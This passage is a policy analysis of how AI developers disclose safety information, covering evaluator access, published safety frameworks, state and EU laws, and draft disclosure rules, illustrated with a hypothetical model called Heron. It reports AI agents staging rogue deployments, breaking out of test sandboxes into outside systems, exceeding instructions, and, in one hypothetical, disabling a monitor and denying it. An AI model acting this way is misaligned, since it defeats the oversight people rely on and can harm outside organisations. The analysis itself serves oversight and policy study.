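A ban on favored access would stop developers from picking sympathetic evaluators. It could also stop most outside testing before release, because evaluators have no right of access. They could still study open models and closed models available to the public, but not the models that companies run internally. In the four-company pilot, METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR could hardly have reached that conclusion by studying only public models.

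A milder rule might let a developer invite one evaluator only if it admits every qualified one. Suppose a credible outside report is worth $10 million to Heron's developer, and each evaluator costs it $1 million in staff time and security. If it may choose three evaluators, it gains $7 million. If 25 qualify and it must admit them all, it would lose $15 million, so it admits none. Ending the rating agencies' exemption seems to have had a similar effect, making companies more guarded.

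The main problem here is that the developer chooses the evaluators, and a rule could prevent that without requiring access for everyone. An independent body could draw three of the 25 names at random. This would cost the same as giving access to three evaluators the developer prefers, and the developer would still benefit overall. However, it would be less sure of a favorable report, and if participation were voluntary, it could decline after seeing the names. METR's pilot let companies leave silently partway through, so a rule of this kind would have to make withdrawals public.

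## Published safety frameworks and the laws behind them

Outsiders rarely see the evidence that METR or CAISI sees, but anyone can read a developer's safety framework. If a rule closed the private channels, a developer would probably make its costly promises in its framework. Such a promise is informative only if outsiders can tell when it applies, someone other than the developer judges whether it was kept, and the developer can't easily rewrite it.

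### What the frameworks promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on December 2. The table compares it with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | Help with chemical or biological weapons, the ability to sabotage important work, automated research | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment |
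| What the company promises | To maintain its safeguards, publish risk reports and set public goals | Adequate safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | A reasoned argument, before release, that the risk is acceptable |
| Who judges | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
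| Who can change it | The board, after consulting a trust | Company leaders, advised by the same group | Google DeepMind, which reviews it at least once a year |
| If rivals are less careful | It may go ahead if the board and the trust approve | It may relax its requirements if it says so publicly | It treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry |

OpenAI makes the strongest written promise. If a model reached the Critical level, OpenAI would have to stop developing it until OpenAI had safeguards good enough for that level. But if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its requirements after confirming that the risks have changed.

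All three companies interpret their own test results. Suppose Heron comes close to a threshold and the results are ambiguous. A developer with sound safeguards loses little by deciding that Heron has crossed it, because it can point to those safeguards and carry on. A developer with weak safeguards would have to delay Heron for two months to improve them, so it has a much stronger reason to decide that Heron falls short. If an outsider interpreted the results, the promise would be a heavier burden for the weak developer, which could no longer avoid the delay by deciding the matter itself.

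### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without such protections.

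This is what CSET calls "tying hands", because a developer that expected its safety work to fall behind would have risked a ruinous delay. But Anthropic could always revise its policy, and did so repeatedly.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four ways it had fallen short. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests hadn't used basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. It judged these lapses to pose minimal risk. It also lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

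In May 2025, Anthropic decided that its next security standard didn't need to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it activated that standard for a new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the relevant dangers didn't depend much on a few employees stealing the model. That may be right, but readers who had relied on the earlier wording got less protection than it described when the standard took effect.

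Anthropic's promise to pause lasted until February 2026. On February 10, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, it released *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that dropped the promise.

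Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally, mainly because the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do research on the best models.

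Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions because of it. But this pressure is a weakness of any promise to pause, because a company that finds such capabilities in its own model may have to pause.

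Critics mostly object to the broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says many people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. In his personal defense of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He concedes people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

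Both points are fair, and together they suggest that the 2023 promise was a weaker signal than many readers thought. A promise ties a company's hands only if breaking it would seriously hurt the company. Anthropic lost some trust, but nine months later it completed the largest initial public offering on record, so investors, at least, don't seem to have punished it much.

### Reports in place of a pause

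Anthropic's current promises are mostly to publish information. Its risk reports must cover any model in internal use that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those already reported. If it identifies such a model between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. It also promises to admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models pose as much risk.

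Anthropic's August report has already given the public information that a system card wouldn't, because it covered an unreleased system called Model 2. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A company that publishes only when it releases a model could have withheld this result.

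Anthropic may also be more honest in the reports than it would have been under the old policy, because bad news no longer commits it to a pause. That also makes the reports a weaker signal, since readers learn what Anthropic thinks of the risk but not whether it would give anything up because of it.

Some of the remaining triggers are hard for an outsider to check. Anthropic would treat research as automated if AI could replace all its research staff at up to five times the cost, or if AI had plausibly doubled the pace of progress. In July 2026 it clarified that progress has to be faster than before, so AI that only made up for a slowdown in human work would not cross the threshold. Applying this test requires estimating how fast the field would have moved without AI.

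External review is mandatory only if a report covers a model that has crossed this threshold and redacts important evidence. This rule has a gap, because a company can avoid redacting evidence by leaving it out of the report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February report contained no specific redactions that METR was asked to comment on, but still relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, such as internal tests. Anthropic has sought outside reviews that the rule didn't require, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can demand one.

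Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals instead of hard commitments. In February 2026, it set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty (a program that pays outsiders to find flaws). It said it had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 1, 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed the goal on October 6, after comparing its automated system with several months of bounty results. This is a better public statement of confidence than most because it includes a date, a comparison and an admission that Anthropic might fail, although the company judged the result itself.

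### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. They concern models that cross the automated-research threshold:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
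- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to keep up, but it does not promise to delay.

The condition about every competitor is hard to meet. If Anthropic had four close rivals, and each independently had an 80% chance of being able to make a strong argument for safety, there would be only a 41% chance that all four could. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about companies that keep most of their results private. In a close race with even one careless competitor, neither promise to delay applies, and Anthropic considers that situation likely enough to plan for.

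Conditional promises can still be useful. If every developer promised to be careful as long as the others were, and each could check on the others, they could all slow down without anyone falling behind. Checking would be difficult because developers would have to show competitors or a trusted outsider the kind of evidence they now share only in private. A broad ban on private briefings could make such an agreement harder to reach.

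Until the conditions hold, though, the promise costs Anthropic nothing. A company with weak safeguards could copy it word for word.

### Have developers kept their word?

Audits that give companies numerical scores are now mostly of historical interest. In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and two colleagues used public evidence alone to score 16 companies on the commitments they had made to the White House since 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. A low score could mean that a company had broken its commitment or had kept it without publishing evidence.

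Later that year, Lily Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria for good risk management. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They graded the quality of the companies' promises, so a company could score poorly while keeping all of them.

More recent evidence consists of individual disputes. Gallagher describes several that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, recorded:

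| Developer | What it had promised | What the Midas Project found | The developer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Not to deploy a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK | It released a coding model that scored 71.9% a week later | The limit didn't apply to a coding model |
| OpenAI | Extra safeguards for models with High cybersecurity ability | Its safeguards against misalignment in GPT-5.3-Codex may have fallen short | The wording was ambiguous and covered only models that can also work alone for long periods |
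| Google | New tests when a model's performance rises materially | It answered questions about a much stronger version of Deep Think by citing tests of an older model | The older tests applied, and it had also run more |

The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, so its findings aren't neutral. But the xAI case needs little interpretation, because xAI had written down a number and anyone could compare 71.9 with 50. The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex was about what a paragraph meant, and no independent body had the authority to settle it before release.

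Precise limits also have a weakness. xAI later released another model that lied 49% of the time on the same test, just inside the limit. A model that lied 51% of the time would have broken the promise, even though it would be hardly less trustworthy.

Anthropic has promised to commission a review of its compliance about once a year. The reviewer will check whether the company followed its main procedures, such as publishing reports on schedule. The reviewer won't judge whether the models are safe, so the review wouldn't catch a bad decision made on time.

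### Admitting to break-ins

Disclosures of failures are harder to dismiss as advertising. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed the four break-ins that later appeared in its prospectus. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

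Anthropic made these admissions while it was preparing to sell shares, so they probably cost it money. They were also specific enough for the affected organizations to contradict. But those organizations might have found the intrusions in their own records, so even a careless developer would have had good reason to disclose the intrusions first.

OpenAI faced similar pressure in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. Separately, the AI evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website, but OpenAI hadn't confirmed this. The public learns less about a company's character from its disclosures when outsiders can find the evidence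 themselves.

The number of incidents a company reports is a poor measure of danger. Suppose Heron and a competitor's model each break out of their tests ten times in a year. If Heron's developer notices eight incidents, the competitor notices two, and both publish everything they find, Heron looks four times as dangerous even though its developer is more careful. Punishing developers according to how many incidents they report would therefore reward those that don't look for them.

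### Delays and calls to slow down

OpenAI halted training twice in three months. In August, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources toward safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (an isolated testing environment). OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September, hours after disclosing the incidents on government websites, and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place.

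These pauses delayed OpenAI, but they followed embarrassing incidents, when almost any developer would have been under pressure to stop. OpenAI also set the condition for resuming, and only OpenAI could judge whether it had been met.

Anthropic's delay in November is a somewhat better signal, because the company says no security incident prompted it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and that the group now following them includes several senior leaders. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general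 release of new advanced models.

Anthropic's 14-day wait may do little to postpone danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland estimates that keeping up the wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

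A signal can be informative without doing any good, like education in Spence's model. Here, though, both the benefit and the signal are weaker if researchers can spend the six weeks improving the methods for the next training run. Anthropic then gives up less than six weeks of progress, and a less careful competitor could more easily do the same.

| Step | Status in early December 2026 | Depends on rivals or a new law? | Main weakness as a signal |
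|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | Taken | No | They followed public incidents |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Under way | No | Other research continues |
| Evaluators working inside Anthropic | Begun | No | Anthropic can redact what they publish |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Promised as an experiment | No | Anthropic decides which models it covers |
| Anthropic's promises to delay if it leads, or if rivals are all careful | Promised | Yes | Anthropic judges whether the conditions hold |
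| A wait of 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers | Proposed | Yes | Supporting it costs little until it becomes law |

Developers give up less by calling for everyone to slow down than by taking any of the steps they have already taken. Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman also called for one, and OpenAI representatives said they had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

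A developer could want a general slowdown for many reasons, such as keeping its lead or gaining time to catch up. Analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the two companies seemed to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, added that future catastrophe is a more comfortable topic for the industry than the military use of AI today. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had been calling for regulation for years.

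Calling for strict regulation is riskier for a chief executive when someone is likely to act on it. In September, President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes", so a chief executive could ask for strict regulation with little chance of getting it. By the end of November, the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and pressure for new restrictions was building, so repeating the request was riskier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation, including mandatory testing and evaluators inside every frontier company. If Anthropic later lobbied against a bill that contained them, everyone could see the contradiction.

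Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. That promise doesn't depend on rivals, but outsiders can't know what the company believes. They can only see what it does, and many of its closest observers are unconvinced. Days before the company's listing, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

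### What the laws require

Until 2026, a developer that broke its own safety framework mainly risked its reputation. California, New York and the European Union have now attached legal penalties to some of the promises in these frameworks. Their laws mostly build on the frameworks developers had already written.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this roughly as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also publish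 a report with each new model, including summaries of its risk assessments.

New York's RAISE Act, as agreed between lawmakers and the governor, largely follows California's law and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. At the end of November 2026, politicians in Washington were still debating whether federal law should override such state laws.

Developers can sign the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act. The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

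| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes | From January 1, 2027 | Yes |
| What the public gets | The framework and a report on each new model | Much the same | Summaries, if needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What authorities get in confidence | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports | The full framework, a full report on each model, and incident reports |
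| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| False statements | Illegal if material | Illegal if material | Punishable when supplied in response to a regulator's request |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

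All three laws create private channels to the authorities, so a strict ban on private briefings would conflict with them. European regulators can learn much more about Heron than the public does, and California's emergency-services office receives summaries of dangers from models that the public has never seen. From 2027, the office will also publish an annual summary of incidents without naming the developers.

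Some of the most useful disclosures of 2026 may not have been compulsory. California's SB 53 requires a developer to report incidents such as an injury caused by an out-of-control model. It also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The four break-ins Anthropic disclosed happened during tests, injured nobody as far as is known, and by its account involved no attempt at concealment, so SB 53 probably didn't require Anthropic to report them. The EU Code is broader because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, but those reports go to regulators.

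California's SB 53 has an unusually broad ban on false statements. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The ban isn't limited to published documents, so it seems to cover what Heron's chief executive tells an investor in private, though someone would have to prove what she said. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers, which makes proof a little more likely.

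SB 53 exempts statements that a developer makes in good faith and that are reasonable under the circumstances, even if they turn out to be wrong. Heron's developer would not have this defense if it said Heron was safe after its own tests had shown that the safeguards failed.

The law punishes lying much more readily than changing one's mind. Anthropic could lawfully drop its promise to pause, as long as it didn't pretend the promise still held.

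### Does liability make claims credible or vague?

As with a prospectus, the threat of a penalty can make public claims credible by deterring false ones. Suppose Heron's developer could earn $50 million by claiming publicly that Heron's safeguards stop at least 95% of attacks. The developer would have a 5% chance of losing in court if the claim were true and a 60% chance if it were false.

A developer with flawed safeguards won't make the claim if the penalty is more than about $83 million, because 60% of that is $50 million. A developer with sound safeguards will make it unless the penalty exceeds $1 billion. Liability therefore makes the claim credible only when the penalty is between those figures, since a smaller penalty deters neither developer and a larger one deters both.

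Now suppose judges understand AI poorly, and the sound developer has a 40% chance of losing. It will make the claim only if the penalty is less than $125 million. Liability still works for some range of penalties, but lawmakers would have to be lucky to set one within that range.

California's maximum fine of $1 million is far too low to matter in either case. If Heron earns $200 million a week, it brings in $1 million in about 50 minutes. The EU's maximum would be $312 million if all of its developer's sales came from Heron. A fine of that size would deter only flawed developers from making the claim if courts were accurate, but it would deter sound ones too if they weren't. The EU's fines don't directly cover advertising claims like this one, but developers also face lawsuits from customers and, if they are publicly traded, from shareholders.

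Liability can make claims credible or vague, depending on how large the penalty is and how accurately courts rule. California's good-faith exemption helps because it reduces the chance that an honest developer loses in court.

SB 53 requires a developer to describe in its safety framework how it approaches certain subjects, but lets the developer decide how specific its promises are. Breaking those promises is illegal. A customer may pay more for a model because of a precise claim about safeguards, but probably not because of a precise threshold in a compliance document. The developer therefore gains almost nothing by making specific promises in its framework, and even a small fine is a reason to avoid them.

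Anthropic's response to the law fits this prediction. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law, and it describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Gallagher argues that the compliance framework is much thinner than the policy because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. But the framework covers some dangers that the policy's thresholds leave out, such as harmful manipulation.

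A company might have innocent reasons to keep a voluntary policy separate from its legally binding one. The voluntary policy can include experiments that would be risky to make binding, and Anthropic might have written a less ambitious policy if every sentence could lead to a fine. But the separation also makes Anthropic's most detailed promises the easiest to drop. If Anthropic falsely claimed to follow its voluntary policy, it could still break California's general ban on misleading statements.

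Amodei wants regulation to add to existing liability for harm, and says complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but doubts that liability alone is enough, because the incentives are misaligned. A lawsuit comes after the harm, and a bankrupt company can't compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

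Gallagher proposes that someone other than the developers write the standards, as an independent board does for company accounts. That would remove the advantage of vagueness, because every developer would have to meet the same specific requirements. She also cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who sees it as a strength that California's law is not prescriptive, because the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. Anthropic has had similar difficulty with its own policy. Since February it has twice revised the threshold for automated research, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize".

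## How a disclosure rule for AI safety could be built

The AI laws of California, New York and the EU set out what developers must publish or report to the authorities, but they don't stop a developer from telling investors something about a model's safety that nobody else hears. Nobody seems to have published a proposal to extend fair-disclosure rules to AI safety. The closest is probably Strauss and colleagues' plan for an AI item on the SEC's Form 8-K, but it would require a company to report a material incident whether or not the company had briefed anyone.

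Most other proposals also require a report after an event or on a fixed date. A fair-disclosure rule applies only when a developer shares information privately, so Heron's developer could avoid publishing a bad result by telling no one. A government that adopted such a rule would also need reporting duties, and it would face much the same choices in drafting either.

### Which developers

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, would cover developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI wants the regulator to keep reviewing the computing threshold because developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing.

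The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would add duties as a developer's revenue and AI spending grow. Roughly five companies would be in its top tier, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong. An earlier draft counted only revenue, so a well-funded lab with no product could have trained frontier models without having to disclose anything.

*AI Model Facts*, from the venture-capital firm a16z, objects that disclosure mandates burden small companies more than large ones. Covering only companies above a high threshold would answer most of this objection. A fair-disclosure rule needs such a threshold even more than a reporting law does, because a start-up might pitch to 50 funds in one round and would have to check every conversation. The rule would also have to cover private companies, most of which are exempt from Regulation FD.

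### Which recipients

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose giving different recipients different amounts of detail. Governments would get the most, including plans for upcoming training runs. Other developers and independent experts would get risk assessments, safeguards, incidents and near misses, but not commercially sensitive details. A developer would receive its competitors' information only if it contributed its own. Kolt and colleagues concede that the categories overlap, because a new alignment technique can be both a safeguard and part of what makes a model capable.

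Developers already share some safety information with each other. In March 2025, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Recipients may use this information only for safety and security. The Forum, which runs the arrangement, says it has led to concrete improvements.

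Developers would probably stop warning competitors about flaws if they had to make those warnings public. A jailbreak that works on Heron may work on four other models, and their developers need to hear about it before attackers do. Whether a briefing triggers public disclosure should therefore depend on what the recipients will do with the information. Investors and customers can reward a developer for a favorable story, while a competitor's security team mostly needs the information to fix a flaw.

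Foreign governments are a harder case. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. Their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that limits on developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited. If each country relied on the other's restraint, inspectors might need to see evidence that neither government wanted to publish, and a strict fair-disclosure rule would make that harder.

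### What counts as important

Disclosure under securities law depends on what a reasonable investor would care about, which leaves out many dangers to other people. A safety rule therefore needs its own test. The Frontier Model Forum wants that test tied to concrete thresholds or kinds of harm. It warns that broad definitions bury serious reports under trivial ones, and that vague definitions lead companies to interpret their duties differently. Its members would have to file the reports, so they benefit from narrow definitions, but the warning is reasonable.

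Precise definitions have gaps too. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes an incident that the Act's definition would miss because it caused no physical damage. The European Commission has tried to fix this with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents.

The America First Policy Institute points to an "undisclosed-models loophole" in the American review process, citing reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June without facing export controls. The institute would require developers to disclose any system that reaches the government's capability threshold, whatever its stage of development, because a developer could otherwise avoid the rule by keeping its strongest model internal.

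A sensible compromise would be a short list of events the rule always covers, plus a general clause. The list could include an escape from a test environment, a failure of safeguards and a change in the developer's own risk rating. The clause could cover anything else that would substantially change an informed outsider's estimate of the chance of serious harm. Adding the clause would make the rule harder to evade, though honest developers would sometimes have to guess what the clause covered.

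A disclosure rule also has to cover good news. Incident reports cover only failures, but a developer raising money is more likely to tell investors about a success.

### How soon

ARI borrows its timetable from the SEC. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their AI research, and report any material change within four business days. They would have to give figures an examiner can check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI outputs humans review. The FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours to report a safety incident.

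Short deadlines can produce unreliable reports. The Frontier Model Forum warns against timetables that assume a company has already found the cause of an incident. UK AISI needed about three months to publish its full investigation of the July tests. A developer could instead report its observations within days and explain the cause later.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, proposes that disclosure start before there is a model to test. A developer could announce when training will begin and end, how much computing power and what kinds of data it will use, and how capable it expects the model to be. Officials could check these details against each other. If Heron's developer planned a record-breaking training run but predicted only a modest improvement, officials would have reason to ask why.

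Belfield also suggests that developers name their outside testers in advance and say how many weeks the testers will have. If a developer promised six weeks and gave them two, everyone could see the difference. Competitors might use the dates to time their own launches, so Belfield would weigh the commercial harm of publishing each item against its value to society.

### What may stay secret

The best argument for exemptions is that publication can spread dangerous knowledge. Belfield proposes publishing the conclusion and giving the details to trusted officials. A developer could say publicly that its security meets its commitments, and tell its government which of RAND's five security levels it has reached and how.

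The proposals differ on whether secrecy should be the default. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* generally favors public disclosure, with some sensitive information going only to the US government. ARI would keep filings about automated research confidential. It would publish summaries of only the parts on safety, evaluation and oversight, along with an annual report that combines information from all developers.

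California lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Trade secrecy deserves less weight than security because it mainly protects the company, while a security redaction can protect the public. An article in Lawfare argues that a strong enough public interest in disclosure should override trade secrecy, and that the government should be able to verify or contest redactions. Without such a check, a developer could hide an embarrassing result by calling it a trade secret.

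### Who checks, and what the penalty is

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues are more hopeful in *Trust but Verify* (2026). They see SB 53 as a way for companies to design their own safety practices while officials check the results, but say California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

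In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI says it wants a stronger CAISI to be the main federal evaluator. The Institute for Security and Technology objects in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that OpenAI's list of obligations depends on steps OpenAI doesn't spell out. For example, officials can't compare reports on severe risks until someone decides how to measure those risks.

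The FRONTIER Act has a different weakness. *Congress moves at tech pace* says that the bill, as introduced, would compel developers to report incidents but give officials no power to demand documents and whistleblowers no protection. In aviation, by contrast, one body collects confidential reports and another, which has subpoena power, investigates crashes. The commentary adds that fewer reported escapes could mean developers had made their models safer or the models had learned to escape only when unobserved.

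ARI would send government examiners into each company, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. Under a fair-disclosure rule, examiners could compare what a developer told investors with what it told the public. They would need slides, recordings or notes, which would give the developer a reason not to keep any.

A duty to publish failures might also lead a developer to stop testing. If a test costs $1 million, Heron has a 20% chance of failing it, and finding the flaw early would save the developer $10 million, then running the test gains the developer $1 million on average. If the developer must publish a failure and would then lose $30 million in sales, running the test loses it $5 million on average. The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that companies "will rationally limit what they share" if sharing exposes them to reporting duties.

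ARI proposes punishing knowing falsehoods and missing records, protecting developers that correct their own mistakes, and never punishing a developer for a truthful disclosure alone. This would remove developers' fear of the regulator but not their fear of losing customers. The regulator would therefore have to require certain tests, and examiners would have to confirm that developers had run them.

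Good records also make smaller fines effective. If a misleading private briefing brings in $200 million and the regulator catches one in ten, the fine has to exceed $2 billion to make such briefings unprofitable. If records and whistleblowers help the regulator catch half, the fine only has to exceed $400 million.

American courts might strike down part of a disclosure rule. a16z points out that the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel companies to speak. A ban on briefing officials could be even harder to defend, because the same amendment protects the right to petition the government.

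### Five rules, three invented cases

The following comparison is analysis, not evidence. It assumes that the developer obeys the rule, that the rule covers briefings to officials as well as investors, and that giving someone access to a model counts as a briefing. The five rules are:

- no restriction on private briefings;
- a ban on them;
- simultaneous publication of whatever the developer says in private;
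- publication after 90 days, with security details removed;
- a public log that records the date, recipient and subject of each briefing, but not its content.

#### Heron finds software flaws

Heron discovers 40 unknown flaws in a popular operating system. Repairs will take 30 days to reach most computers, and skilled attackers could exploit a published description within two days. Publishing immediately would leave users exposed for four weeks.

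| Rule | What officials learn | What the public learns | Does the developer gain from a costly signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | All the details | Nothing | Little, because officials already have proof |
| Ban | Only what is safe to publish | The same | Perhaps, but a delay is hard to explain without details |
| Simultaneous publication | Only what is safe to publish | The same | Perhaps, as under a ban |
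| Delayed publication | All the details | The number and severity of the flaws, after repairs | Yes, if it holds Heron back until then |
| Public log | All the details | That a cybersecurity briefing took place | Little, because the log doesn't explain a delay |

Delayed publication works best here. It resembles how security researchers usually report flaws, telling the software's maker first and the public later. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* applies this approach to AI abilities that can help both attackers and defenders. It recommends that developers build working relationships with defenders in government and at other AI companies before they need them.

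A developer could make the delayed report more credible by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of it on the day of the briefing. This short code reveals nothing about the flaws, but once the report is public, anyone with the original file can use the code to confirm that the developer hasn't rewritten it. If the report is redacted, an official who holds the full version could check it instead. The report would also show the public why the developer had held Heron back, which would make that decision better evidence of care.

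#### Heron fails an alignment test

In a test, Heron switches off a monitoring tool and then denies doing so. Publishing this result would help attackers very little but would alarm investors. As in the earlier example with two audiences, the developer gains 2 if officials learn of the flaw and help contain it, and loses 5 if investors learn of it.

| Rule | What officials learn | What the public learns | Does the developer gain from a costly signal? |
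|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | The failure | Nothing | No, because a pause would only raise questions |
| Ban | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | No, for the same reason |
| Simultaneous publication | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Only if it has decided to admit the failure |
| Delayed publication | The failure | The failure and any repair, 90 days later | Yes, if it can pause and fix the flaw |
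| Public log | The failure, if such meetings are routine | That a meeting took place | Little |

If private briefings are banned or must be published simultaneously, the developer can tell officials only by telling investors too, and would end up 3 worse off. With a 90-day delay before publication, it may be able to announce the repair along with the failure. If that cuts the loss with investors to 1, the developer comes out 1 ahead by telling officials. A pause also becomes a useful signal, because a developer that can fix the flaw quickly loses less by pausing than one that can't. If nobody knows how to fix the flaw, the delay only postpones the loss, and the developer may stay silent.

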